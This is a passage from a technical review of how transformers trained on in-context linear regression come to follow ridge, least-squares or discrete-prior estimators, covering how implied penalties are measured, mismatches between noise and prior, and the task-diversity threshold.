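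If two formulas give estimates $\hat w_A$ and $\hat w_B$ on the same context, their predictions differ by $x_\star \cdot (\hat w_A - \hat w_B)$. Among queries of a given length, the difference is largest when the query points along $\hat w_A - \hat w_B$ and zero when the query is perpendicular to it. In the three-example prompt from the first section, the least-squares and ridge estimates differ by $(0.8875, -0.6625)$. The query (0.53, 0.71) is perpendicular to this vector, which is why both methods predicted 0.279 there. At (0.8, −0.6), which is almost parallel to it, they predict 2.26 and 1.15. Choosing the direction of queries this way does not take them outside the training range, because normally distributed queries point in every direction equally often.

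The context also affects how easily the two penalties can be told apart. If it covers a direction with strength $s$, ridge regression multiplies the true weight in that direction by $s/(s+\lambda)$, apart from noise. The multipliers for penalties $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ differ most at $s = \sqrt{\lambda_1 \lambda_2}$. For penalties of 0.04 and 1, this is 0.2, far less than a typical example contributes along its own direction. Both penalties give a weight of zero in any direction the context misses entirely, so those directions don't help distinguish them. The most informative contexts therefore have about as many examples as dimensions, because some direction then usually has weak but nonzero coverage.

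If the rival is the discrete-prior estimator, whose prior covers only the $M$ training tasks, new tasks separate the candidates best. As examples accumulate, both this estimator and ridge regression approach the true weights on a training task, but only ridge regression does so on a new task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* therefore used 500 prompts from unseen tasks and 500 from training tasks in its tests.

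### Distances between predictors

Akyürek and colleagues defined the squared prediction difference between two predictors $f$ and $g$ as

$$\text{SPD}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_{C, x_\star}\Bigl[\bigl(f(C, x_\star) - g(C, x_\star)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

This measure detects disagreements between two predictors that are equally accurate on average, which a comparison of test losses would miss. The squared prediction difference between the reference estimators provides a scale for judging whether a value is small.

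Their second measure compares weight vectors. The experimenter keeps the context fixed, asks the network for predictions at many queries $x'_j$, and finds the vector that reproduces these predictions best:

$$\hat w_f = \arg\min_v \sum_j \bigl(f(C, x'_j) - v \cdot x'_j\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{ILWD}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat w_f - \hat w_g \rVert^2 .$$

ILWD stands for implicit linear weight difference. If both predictors are linear in the query and the inputs have uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the two measures are equal. When the reference formula is linear and the first measure is larger than the second, the difference comes from the network's predictions being nonlinear in the query.

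Akyürek and colleagues found such curvature. With fewer examples than dimensions, their network's predictions were only partly linear in the query, and they became more linear as the context grew. In a linear task, the posterior mean is $x_\star \cdot \mathbb{E}[w \mid C]$, which is linear in the query under every task prior, so a curved predictor can't match the posterior mean under any of them. An implied weight vector should be reported with the $R^2$ of its fit, the share of the variance in the network's predictions that the vector explains.

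*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* uses a third measure, which locates a network between two references. With $g_R$ for ridge regression and $g_D$ for the discrete-prior estimator, it is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{dist}(f, g_R) - \operatorname{dist}(f, g_D)}{\operatorname{dist}(g_R, g_D)}, \qquad d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{r + 1}{2},$$

where dist is the Euclidean distance between predictions. The result is 0 for a network that matches ridge regression and 1 for one that matches the discrete-prior estimator.

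A relative distance of 0.5 is ambiguous. If the references are 1 apart, a network at distance 0.5 from each scores 0.5, but so does a network at distance 5 from each, which resembles neither. To distinguish these cases, the researchers mixed the two reference predictors, using the relative distance as the mixing weight, and measured the network's distance from the mixture. This distance was large early in training. They applied their theory to regression networks only once it had fallen to within 10% of its range from its minimum.

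### Estimating lambda from the outputs

Comparing the network with a list of ridge formulas gives a rough estimate of $\lambda$. A finer estimate uses the way shrinkage fades as the context grows. Choose contexts whose $n$ inputs cover all directions equally, so that $X^\top X = nI$. In $d$ dimensions, repeating each coordinate axis $n/d$ times at length $\sqrt d$ does this, and $\sqrt d$ is also the typical length of a training input. Averaged over label noise, the ridge estimate is then the true weight vector multiplied by

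$$a_n = \frac{n}{n + \lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = n\left(\frac{1}{a_n} - 1\right).$$

The experimenter knows $w$ and can compute the fraction from the implied weights as $a_n = \hat w_f \cdot w / \lVert w \rVert^2$. The table shows invented results for two networks in eight dimensions.

| Examples | Fraction, network A | Implied $\lambda$ | Fraction, network B | Implied $\lambda$ |
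|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 32 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 8.0 |

With eight examples, both networks look like ridge regression with $\lambda = 2$. On longer contexts, network A still matches it, but no fixed ridge penalty fits network B. Training without label noise but with the output penalty $\alpha a^2$ from above would produce B's flat curve if $\alpha = 0.25$, since $1/1.25 = 0.8$. A single gradient step of size 0.4 on the average squared error, starting from zero, would produce the same curve, because on these contexts the step returns $0.8w$ at every length.

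Short contexts also give a more precise estimate of $\lambda$. For network A, an error of 0.01 in the fraction shifts the implied $\lambda$ by about 0.13 with eight examples and by about 0.36 with 32. Running the same fit on a control network with ordinary training would show how much of an apparent penalty comes from the method.

On ordinary random prompts, the shrinkage differs between directions, so no single fraction describes it. The experimenter can instead search for the $\lambda$ that minimizes the squared difference between the network's predictions and those of the ridge formula on the same prompts. The difference that remains at the best $\lambda$ shows whether ridge regression describes the network.

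### What outputs leave open

Even a perfect fit to the predictions does not identify a unique objective, because multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change its minimizer. The value of $\lambda$ determines only the ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, not the individual variances, so a fully trained network that saw a noise variance of 0.04 and a task variance of 1 gives the same predictions as one that saw 0.4 and 10.

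The outer loss is also hard to recover. Gribonval and Nikolova cite a theorem that, under mild smoothness conditions, the losses whose best prediction is always the mean are exactly those of the form $h(y) - h(a) - h'(a)(y - a)$, where $y$ is the target, $a$ is the prediction and $h$ is strictly convex. These losses are called Bregman divergences. Choosing $h(y) = y^2$ gives squared error, while $h(y) = y^4$ gives a loss that penalizes the same error far more when the target and prediction are large in magnitude. A network that reached the optimum under either loss would output the same posterior mean.

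Gribonval and Nikolova also warn against reading a penalty as a belief about the data. When weights come from a Laplace distribution and there are few measurements with little noise, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights estimates them worse than a ridge penalty does, even though the absolute-value penalty seems to imply a Laplace prior. Its estimates are close to the posterior mean for a prior with heavier tails. Someone who recovered this penalty from a network's outputs and concluded that its training tasks had Laplace weights could therefore be wrong about the training distribution.

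A prior and a loss can also trade off against each other. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked this out for experiments in which people estimate, for instance, the orientation of a bar. Their model observer combines a prior with a noisy signal and minimizes the expected $p$-th power of the error. If the noise is small and the same on every trial, an observer with prior $\pi_1$ and exponent $p_1$ responds just like an observer with exponent $p_2$ and prior

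$$\pi_2(\theta) \propto \pi_1(\theta)\, J(\theta)^{(p_2 - p_1)/4},$$

where $\theta$ here stands for the stimulus and $J(\theta)$ for the precision with which the signal encodes it. In a simulation with 10,000 trials, models with different exponents fitted the data equally well, and each wrong exponent came with a wrong prior. If the precision is the same for all stimuli, the extra factor is constant, so the prior can be recovered although the loss cannot.

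Hahn and colleagues proved that responses at several noise levels usually remove the ambiguity, even if the experimenter does not know the levels. Varying the context length could help in a similar way in regression, because more examples leave less uncertainty, which is another reason to fit $\lambda$ over several lengths. It would not help distinguish a squared outer loss from an absolute one in the Gaussian setup, because both lead to the same predictions at every length.

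Finding an objective that fits means little if the experimenter puts no limits on the candidates. *Observing the Observer (I)*, which studies how to infer people's beliefs and aims from their decisions, cites the complete class theorem, under which some pair of prior and loss always makes the observed decisions optimal. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the one that perfect inference from its behaviour would recover. By this definition, even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, although it has no mesa-objective. Fitting formulas to outputs can recover only a behavioural objective, and the result is informative because the experimenter fixed a short list of formulas beforehand.

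### Evidence from inside the network

Evidence about the mesa-objective has to come from inside the network, particularly from its activations (intermediate values). When Akyürek and colleagues decoded $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weight vector, probes with a nonlinear layer did better than linear ones, so the network does not store these quantities in the plain form that theoretical constructions use.

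Neither quantity gives much information about the penalty. Ridge regression uses $X^\top y$ whatever the penalty, and so does the first step of gradient descent. On contexts that cover all directions equally, the ridge estimate at a given context length is a fixed multiple of the least-squares estimate, so a linear probe that decodes one can decode the other equally well. To tell the two estimates apart, the experimenter has to probe on contexts that cover some directions more than others.

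Decoding a quantity also does not show that the network uses it. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tested this by editing activations. They trained 25 transformers of different sizes on noiseless problems with a single weight, $y = wx$, and changed the activations to values that should correspond to $w = 0.5$. The outputs followed the edit fully in four networks, partly in five and not at all in 16. In some networks, which had stored $w$ in a quadratic form, the edit produced both 0.5 and −0.5.

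The smaller networks often had no decodable weight $w$, and they may be able to solve the task without one. With one example $(x_1, y_1)$, the answer for a query $x_2$ is $(x_2/x_1)\,y_1$, which a network can compute from the ratio of the inputs without forming $w = y_1/x_1$. A successful edit is strong evidence that the network computes with $w$, but failure is harder to interpret because the network may store $w$ in a second place or in a form that the edit did not match.

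Networks that follow the same formula can also differ internally. The least-squares formula in Hagiwara's experiment divides by the variance of the context inputs. Hagiwara showed by construction that a network can do this with layer normalization, a standard operation that divides activations by their standard deviation. If a trained network works this way, the reciprocal of that standard deviation should correlate with the reciprocal of the input variance. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs, and a run with a correlation of 0.35 was more accurate than one of those two. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, which describes an earlier version of the experiment, the most accurate run had a correlation of only 0.51. The error does not identify the algorithm either, since four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step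 size had an error of 0.000061, close to the best network's 0.000058.

Editing the penalty itself would be a more direct test of the inner objective. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) describes a procedure for editing a continuous quantity in vectors from a language model. The procedure reduces the vectors to their principal components and fits a regression that predicts the quantity from those components. It then shifts a vector along the fitted direction towards the desired value and puts it back into the model.

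In the standard regression setup, however, $\lambda$ is the same for every prompt. The penalty is implicit in the trained weights, and no activation varies with $\lambda$, so the regression has nothing to fit. To make the penalty editable, the builder would have to vary the noise level between prompts, so that the network must estimate the noise from each context and carry the estimate through its layers.

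## Changing the noise level and the penalty

A network trained at one noise level has a single penalty built into its weights, $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. If later prompts contain more or less noise, that penalty is wrong for them. A builder can create a mismatch by training at one noise level and testing at another. The inner objective still agrees with the training loss, but it differs from the intended objective if the builder wanted accurate predictions at every noise level. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) also uses $\lambda$, but for a separate penalty on the weights of the attention layer during training.

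### What the wrong penalty costs

Take contexts that cover all directions equally, so that $X^\top X = nI$, and let the task weights have variance $\tau^2 = 1$. The earlier formula for the expected squared error per coordinate becomes

$$\frac{\lambda^2 + n\sigma^2}{(n+\lambda)^2}.$$

The $\lambda^2$ term comes from shrinking the true weights, and the $n\sigma^2$ term from noise that gets into the estimate.

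Suppose a builder trains a low-noise network with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and a high-noise network with $\sigma^2 = 4$. Each follows its own ridge formula exactly, and the builder tests each at the other's noise level.

| Examples | Low-noise network at $\sigma^2 = 4$ | Best possible | High-noise network at $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
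| 64 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.0069 | 0.0039 |

With four examples, the low-noise network is barely better than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1. It multiplies the least-squares estimate by 0.94 instead of halving it. The high-noise network makes the opposite mistake and halves an estimate that is nearly right.

Subtracting the best possible error gives the cost of the wrong penalty:

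$$\frac{n(\lambda - \sigma^2)^2}{(n+\lambda)^2(n+\sigma^2)}.$$

On long contexts, this extra error falls as $1/n^2$ and the best possible error falls as $1/n$, so the extra error shrinks even as a fraction of the best possible error. That fraction shrinks more slowly when the true noise is weak. At 64 examples, the high-noise network still has nearly twice the best possible error, while the low-noise network is only about 5% above it.

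Training on heavy noise and testing on light noise is also the safer design. Small errors are the most common in any Gaussian, so no single label in a light-noise prompt would be unusual in the high-noise network's training data. When a network trained on light noise is tested on heavy noise, about a third of the labels have errors at least four times the standard deviation of its training noise. Its outputs on such prompts may not follow any formula fitted to its outputs on training prompts.

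### What trained networks do at other noise levels

The table is based on the assumption that a network keeps using its old $\lambda$ when the noise changes. Akyürek and colleagues found that the best-fitting penalty was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, but they compared each network with the formula for its own training data, so their result does not show whether this assumption is true.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained and tested networks on 20-dimensional problems with noise standard deviations from 0 to 1. They measured errors against the clean value at the query. When the test noise was above 0.5, networks trained on noisy labels did significantly better than those trained with little or no noise. When the test noise was low, networks with six or twelve layers did about equally well after training on heavy noise or none.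 Only a three-layer network was noticeably less accurate after training on heavy noise.

This is roughly what fixed penalties would produce. With 40 clean examples in 20 dimensions, a ridge penalty of 1 adds only about 0.004 to the error per coordinate, too little to notice in most comparisons of average error. But Cheng and colleagues did not estimate each network's penalty, and one of their observations is hard to reconcile with a fixed $\lambda$. When there are about as many examples as dimensions, least squares turns the noise in weakly covered directions into very large errors. A network trained without noise should have $\lambda = 0$ and show the same peak in error. The network they tested instead kept improving as the context passed 20 examples, so it must have been shrinking its estimates in a way that its training data did not require. Perhaps a network of fixed depth cannot exactly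 invert a nearly singular matrix.

The builder therefore has exact control over $\lambda$ only on prompts like the training prompts. The penalty may change on other prompts, so it has to be measured there, and the shrinkage method from the previous section can measure it. With 16 examples and equal coverage, a network that keeps $\lambda = 4$ shrinks the weights to 0.80 of their true values at every noise level. If the network instead set the penalty by estimating the noise from the context, the fraction would rise to about 0.98 at $\sigma^2 = 0.25$.

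### Repairing the error with attention temperature

In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Doğan analyse a network that certainly keeps its penalty, because they set its weights by formula instead of training them. It has one attention layer with a simplified softmax. For standard normal inputs and tasks, the layer estimates the weight vector as approximately

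$$\frac{X^\top y}{n + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the training noise variance. This is ridge regression with $X^\top X$ replaced by its average, $nI$.

In a standard transformer, the attention temperature $T$ divides the dot products before the softmax, so a higher temperature spreads attention more evenly over the prompt. In this layer, it multiplies the estimated weight vector by $1/T$. When the context covers all directions equally, this rescaling can completely correct a wrong penalty. With four examples, the low-noise network above multiplies the least-squares estimate by $4/4.25$, and setting $T = 1.88$ changes this to the correct factor of one half.

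On random contexts the repair is only partial. Demir and Doğan proved a formula for the test error when both the dimension and the context length are large. With standard normal inputs and tasks and very little training noise, it reduces to

$$\frac{1}{T^2}\Bigl(1 + \frac{d+\sigma^2}{n}\Bigr) - \frac{2}{T} + 1$$

per coordinate, leaving out the noise on the query label itself. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance at test time. The best temperature is $T = 1 + (d + \sigma^2)/n$, so noise matters less as the context grows.

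Their simulations used 50 dimensions and training noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 50 examples, the layer's error moved further from that of the posterior mean as the test noise increased, and Demir and Doğan report that the best temperature closed this gap. The formula shows how much of the gap it can close:

| Test noise variance | Error at $T = 1$ | Error at the best $T$ | Error of the posterior mean |
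|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (as in training) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The correction is nearly complete only under very heavy noise. In the top row, where the noise is unchanged, the layer does no better than always predicting zero, and a temperature of 2 halves its error. This part of the correction compensates for replacing $X^\top X$ with its average. At the best temperature, the estimate is about $X^\top y/(n + d + \sigma^2)$. Without noise, this is almost exactly what Ahn and colleagues derived for a trained single layer. A trained layer would therefore already include the correction for $d$, leaving only the much smaller correction for noise.

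Choosing the best temperature also requires knowing the test noise. For standard transformers, Demir and Doğan suggest a rule of thumb, which they describe as preliminary, based on the mean and spread of the attention scores. They tried it on the language model Llama2-7B, which answered science questions after seeing examples with some wrong answers. Adjusting the temperature improved accuracy, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers. In their test on a GPT-2 model trained for regression, they changed the spread of the inputs, not the noise.

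Changing the noise level gives precise control over $\lambda$ in training, but it produces only a small divergence, which shrinks with each additional example. The mismatch also looks more like a mistaken belief about the noise than a different goal, because the same formula would give the best predictions if it used the correct noise variance.

### How mixed noise levels remove the mismatch

The mismatch largely disappears if the training prompts vary in noise level. The network can then lower its loss by estimating the noise in each context and adjusting the shrinkage to match.

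How well the model can estimate the noise level depends on the length of the context. When the number of examples $n$ exceeds the dimension $d$, the usual estimate of the noise variance is the sum of squared least-squares residuals divided by $n - d$. For 20 examples in ten dimensions and Gaussian noise, this estimate has a typical relative error of about 45%. When $n$ is at most $d$, least squares fits the labels perfectly and leaves no residuals, so the model can only compare the size of the labels with what the inputs and the task prior would produce without noise. Noise is therefore hardest to estimate on short contexts, where the penalty matters most.

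In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear attention networks with one to seven layers on this problem. Each prompt had 20 examples in ten dimensions, and its noise standard deviation was drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum of up to 7. They compared versions with full weight matrices, with diagonal ones, and with a further restriction that prevented the layers from using label size to adjust their updates.

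The restricted networks performed about as well as ridge regression that used the same noise level for every prompt. The full and diagonal networks did much better. With five or more layers, they matched or beat a ridge formula that estimated the noise from the residuals and had two extra parameters tuned to the problem. They did so even though, unlike the formula, they cannot invert a matrix directly.

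The diagonal networks are simple enough to show how the adjustment works. One part of a layer rescales every label according to

$$y_i \leftarrow \Bigl(1 + \omega \sum_j y_j^2\Bigr)\, y_i .$$

If $\omega$ is negative, larger labels lead to more shrinkage, which is appropriate when part of their size comes from noise. Another part reduces the effective step size when the residuals are large. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to handle two possible noise levels as the context length goes to infinity. In their experiments with uniformly distributed noise levels, however, two-layer networks behaved as if every prompt had the same noise level, from the middle of the range. With three or more layers, results improved quickly across the whole range.

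The restricted version is more useful for building a mismatch. Its penalty is wrong on most training prompts, and training cannot correct it because the layers cannot adjust to the noise level. Its inner objective therefore differs from the training loss, even when the training data mixes noise levels. However, the builder no longer chooses $\lambda$ directly, because training sets it to the best compromise for the whole range of noise levels.

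A network's performance at the noise levels used in training is a poor guide to its performance at other levels. When the training prompts had a noise standard deviation of either 1 or 3, the full networks had a lower loss than the diagonal ones at those two levels but a higher loss at levels absent from training.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, studied shifts in noise level using networks that predict both a label and the uncertainty of that prediction. During training, the noise variance differed between tasks and averaged about 1. On prompts like those in training, the networks came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which combines the training prior over noise levels with the evidence in the context. They then tested the networks on noise with standard deviations of about 0.5,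 2 and 4. The Bayes-optimal predictor starts from the wrong prior in these tests, but its uncertainty estimates approach the correct values as the number of examples grows. The networks diverged from this predictor when the shift was large, though those trained on 65,536 combinations of task and noise level diverged less than those trained on 4,096.

A builder who mixes noise levels can therefore still get a mismatch by testing far outside their range, but has no formula to predict it. Liu and colleagues measured these departures in the predicted uncertainty, so their result does not show which penalty the networks applied to the labels.

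Networks can also infer hidden properties of the prompt other than its noise level. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes networks trained on a mixture of task families, where the prompt does not state which family produced it. With enough context, their error approached that of a predictor given the family. Raising the noise standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the number of examples needed to identify the family. When a property varies across the training data, a network can generally reduce its error by inferring that property, so a builder who wants the network to assume a fixed value has to hold the property constant in training.

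### Noise of another shape

Changing the shape of the noise should alter the data term of the inner objective, which changing $\lambda$ cannot do. For example, if a problem has one weight and no penalty, and its three examples all have input 1 and have labels 0.9, 1.1 and 5, least squares returns the average label, 2.33. If the noise has a Laplace distribution with scale 0.5, the most probable weight is the median, 1.1, and the posterior mean is 1.35.

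If the third label changes from 5 to 10, the least-squares answer rises to 4, while the posterior mean stays at 1.35. The ridge prediction changes in proportion to the change in any one label, whatever the penalty, so moving one label far enough from the others can make it differ from the posterior mean by any amount. A network trained on Laplace noise would therefore differ from ridge regression much more visibly than one with the wrong $\lambda$, at least on prompts with outliers.

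No published experiment appears to have trained a network on Laplace noise with squared-error loss and compared its predictions with the matching posterior mean. *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, training twelve-layer networks with Bernoulli, exponential, gamma, Poisson and Student-t noise. The networks generally matched or beat least squares, ridge regression and absolute-error regression. The paper interprets this as evidence that networks adapt their effective loss to the noise in the prompt.

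Several features of the experiment weaken that interpretation. The networks in the noise experiments were trained on absolute error (the paper's conclusion says squared error), so the outer loss changed along with the noise. Four of the five noise types also have a positive mean in the form the paper gives. A network can learn to subtract a constant offset, but the comparison formulas have no intercept, so part of the network's advantage may come from removing the offset rather than from the shape of the noise. Absolute-error regression is also the wrong benchmark for exponential noise. This noise is never negative, so the most probable weight vector must leave every residual at zero or above, a condition the benchmark does not impose.

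The offset problem does not affect the Student-t result, because this noise is symmetric around zero. With two degrees of freedom, the noise has infinite variance, so extreme outliers are common. As the number of examples grew, the network's error fell, and the error of one version of absolute-error regression fell by less. Least squares and ridge regression did not improve. This is good evidence that the network's data term was not squared error, but Cao and colleagues compared only errors, so the result does not identify the objective that replaced it.

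Their paper also changes the shape of the penalty by changing the task prior. With noiseless labels and exponentially distributed weights, which are never negative, the network outperformed the standard formulas on contexts of up to about 30 examples. With Laplace-distributed weights, its advantage disappeared at about 25 examples. It had no advantage when the weight vectors all had length 1 and were spread evenly over all directions. Like the effect of a wrong $\lambda$, the effect of a mismatch in the prior's shape therefore disappears when the context is long enough.

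Adding unusual noise only at test time is a different experiment, because training has already fixed the network's data term. Cheng and colleagues did this with networks trained on clean labels. For each type of noise, they estimated the highest level at which accuracy stayed comparable to the noiseless case. If a network followed a fixed ridge formula, its average error would depend on the noise only through its mean square, because each input is as likely as its negative. Their thresholds correspond to a mean square of about 0.20 for Gaussian noise, 0.22 for Poisson and 0.30 for exponential, but more than 1 for uniform noise. Unless the uniform estimate is unreliable, the networks were not following a fixed linear formula on these prompts.

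### Different noise on context and query labels

$\lambda$ depends on the noise in the context labels, not the query labels, because independent noise with mean zero on the query labels leaves the best predictions unchanged. A network trained on contexts with $\sigma^2 = 4$ and clean query labels should learn $\lambda = 4$, just as it would with noisy query labels. Query noise with a nonzero mean would add that mean to every prediction but would not change the shrinkage.

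In the usual training procedure, each label is first a target and then part of the context for later predictions. To separate the two noise levels, the builder would have to supply a noisy copy of each label for the context and a clean copy as the target. No published experiment appears to have varied the two levels separately in training. Cheng and colleagues compared predictions from noisy contexts with clean query values, but only in testing.

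Query noise does affect the inner objective if it depends on the context noise. The least-squares target that Hagiwara used is an extreme case. It equals the true value $w \cdot x_\star$ plus the error that the context noise causes in the least-squares prediction, and the best $\lambda$ for it is zero.

A builder could include only a fraction $\rho$ of that error in the target. The best prediction is then

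$$(1-\rho)\, x_\star \cdot \hat w_\lambda + \rho\, x_\star \cdot \hat w_{\text{OLS}},$$

with $\lambda$ at its correct value for the context noise. On the four-example contexts with $\sigma^2 = 4$, ridge regression keeps half of the least-squares estimate, and $\rho = 0.5$ would raise this to three quarters. The network would make the same mistake on its own training prompts, without any change in the noise at test time. As with any computed target, the mismatch would be with the goal of predicting labels.

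## Restricting the set of training tasks

A longer prompt reduces the harm from a wrong noise level but can increase the harm from a wrong task prior. If every training prompt uses one of only $M$ weight vectors, the estimate with the lowest training loss moves towards the closest of those vectors as the prompt adds examples from a new task, and the remaining error never disappears.

### The estimator for a finite set of tasks

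If the $M$ training tasks are equally likely, Bayes' rule weights each one by how well it fits the context. The posterior mean is

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m w_m, \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp\bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m \cdot x_i)^2\bigr)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_l \cdot x_i)^2\bigr)} .$$

Researchers call this discrete-prior estimator dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. Its data term is the same squared error as in ridge regression, but its penalty is constant on the training tasks and infinite everywhere else.

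The effect appears in a one-dimensional case with two training tasks, $w = -1$ and $w = +1$, and noise variance 0.25. The tasks have mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal prior, so the matching ridge formula has $\lambda = 0.25$. Suppose the true weight is 0.5, which is not a training task, and every example has input 1 and label 0.5, with zero noise. After one example, the squared error is 0.25 for $w = +1$ and 2.25 for $w = -1$. Each task's probability is proportional to $\exp(-\text{error}/2\sigma^2)$, with $2\sigma^2 = 0.5$, so +1 is about 55 times as probable as −1. The average of the two weights, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.96, while ridge regression estimates 0.5/1.25 = 0.40.

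| Examples | dMMSE, true weight 0.5 | Ridge, true weight 0.5 | dMMSE, true weight 0.1 | Ridge, true weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The prior allows only the weights +1 and −1. Eight labels that all fall one noise standard deviation short of +1 are evidence against +1, but they are much stronger evidence against −1, which is left with a probability of about $10^{-14}$. More examples only make the wrong answer, +1, more certain. With a true weight of 0.1, the estimate starts at 0.38 and moves further from the truth with every example.

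dMMSE predicts far more accurately than ridge regression on the training tasks. With eight examples at input 1 from the task $w = +1$, its expected squared error is below a millionth, compared with 0.03 for ridge regression. Memorizing the two tasks therefore lowers a network's training loss.

In higher dimensions, even a large set of tasks leaves wide gaps. If the training tasks come from a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions, a typical new task is a vector of length 2.8, and only about one of 16,384 training tasks lies within a distance of 1 of it. By comparison, the ridge regression estimate from 16 examples with noise variance 0.25 is typically about 0.5 from the true vector. Halving the distance to the nearest training task would take $2^8 = 256$ times as many tasks.

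### The task diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied $M$ and compared the trained networks with both formulas. Their problems had eight dimensions, up to 16 examples and noise variance 0.25. They drew the training tasks from a standard normal distribution, and every prompt combined one of these tasks with fresh inputs and noise. The main network had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step, or 128 million prompts in all. Even with 32,768 tasks, each task appeared in about 3,900 prompts.

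With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's loss stayed close to that of dMMSE, and the network was nearly optimal on the training tasks but poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks $M$ increased further, the network's loss approached that of ridge regression. The network became much more accurate than dMMSE on new tasks but no longer matched dMMSE's loss on the training tasks.

The change was gradual, so the researchers located a threshold by adding training data. Training on each task more often should bring a network closer to dMMSE for any $M$. Raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024 prompts did so for $M$ up to $2^{14}$. From $2^{15}$ tasks on, the extra data instead brought the predictions closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new ones. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch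 size gave the same result, as did drawing the weights from a Laplace distribution.

One possible explanation is that the network cannot store so many vectors precisely and uses a blurred version of dMMSE. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each training task in the prior with a Gaussian and chose the width that gave the best accuracy on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the transformer was still more accurate than this smoothed estimator.

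A network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as dMMSE on tasks halfway between two training tasks, rescaled to the average length of the pair. A network trained on 1,024 tasks did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

Averaging the weights of two smaller, four-layer networks gave similar evidence. One had been trained on $M$ tasks and the other on a fresh task in every prompt. For $M$ above about $2^{13}$, the averaged network had almost the same training loss as the two originals, but for smaller $M$ its loss was much higher. Networks trained on many tasks therefore seem to reach the same region of weight space as networks trained on unlimited tasks.

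### A different mismatch on each side

Below the threshold, a well-trained network follows dMMSE, which minimizes the training loss but doesn't meet the builder's goal of handling any linear task. Above the threshold, it follows ridge regression, which meets that goal but doesn't minimize the training loss.

The mismatch above the threshold is unusual because the network has enough layers to do ridge regression well and the builder has not frozen any part of it, yet training leaves a known improvement unused. This mismatch is harmless, and a tester could detect it only by giving the network prompts from training tasks and finding that its predictions do not use the finite list. The mismatch below the threshold is more useful for a model organism because it causes large errors on new tasks, however many examples the prompt contains, while tests on fresh prompts from the training tasks show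 nothing wrong.

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it differs from the posterior mean under the distribution that produced the training data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* disputes the label because its Bayesian account includes a bias towards simple predictors and can therefore favour ridge regression. Both papers describe the same predictions but disagree about which prior defines Bayesian behaviour.

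### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained a larger, twelve-layer network on problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, with a fixed signal-to-noise ratio and up to twice as many examples as dimensions. The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks, so it doubled each time the dimension doubled, whereas the number of tasks that dMMSE needs to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. With $2^{20}$ training tasks, the network's predictions stayed close to those of ridge regression in every dimension tested, while dMMSE's predictions moved further from them as the dimension grew.

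Lu and colleagues derived a transition with the same linear scaling in an exactly solvable model, a single layer of linear attention. The layer does well on its training tasks but badly on new ones unless the number of training tasks is large relative to the dimension. But this layer cannot compute the exponential weights in dMMSE. It essentially multiplies $X^\top y$ by a fixed matrix, and the best matrix depends on the training tasks mainly through their covariance. With a few times as many tasks as dimensions, that covariance is already nearly the same as for unlimited tasks. The linear scaling in this model may therefore have a different cause than in full transformers.

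A builder can lower the threshold with weight decay, a standard training option that shrinks the network's weights a little at every step. Weight decay acts on $\theta$, whereas the ridge penalty acts on the estimate of $w$. Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell consistently. However, above the threshold, the networks with more weight decay were further from ridge regression. Weight decay therefore makes memorization easier to prevent, but it also makes the inner objective less exact.

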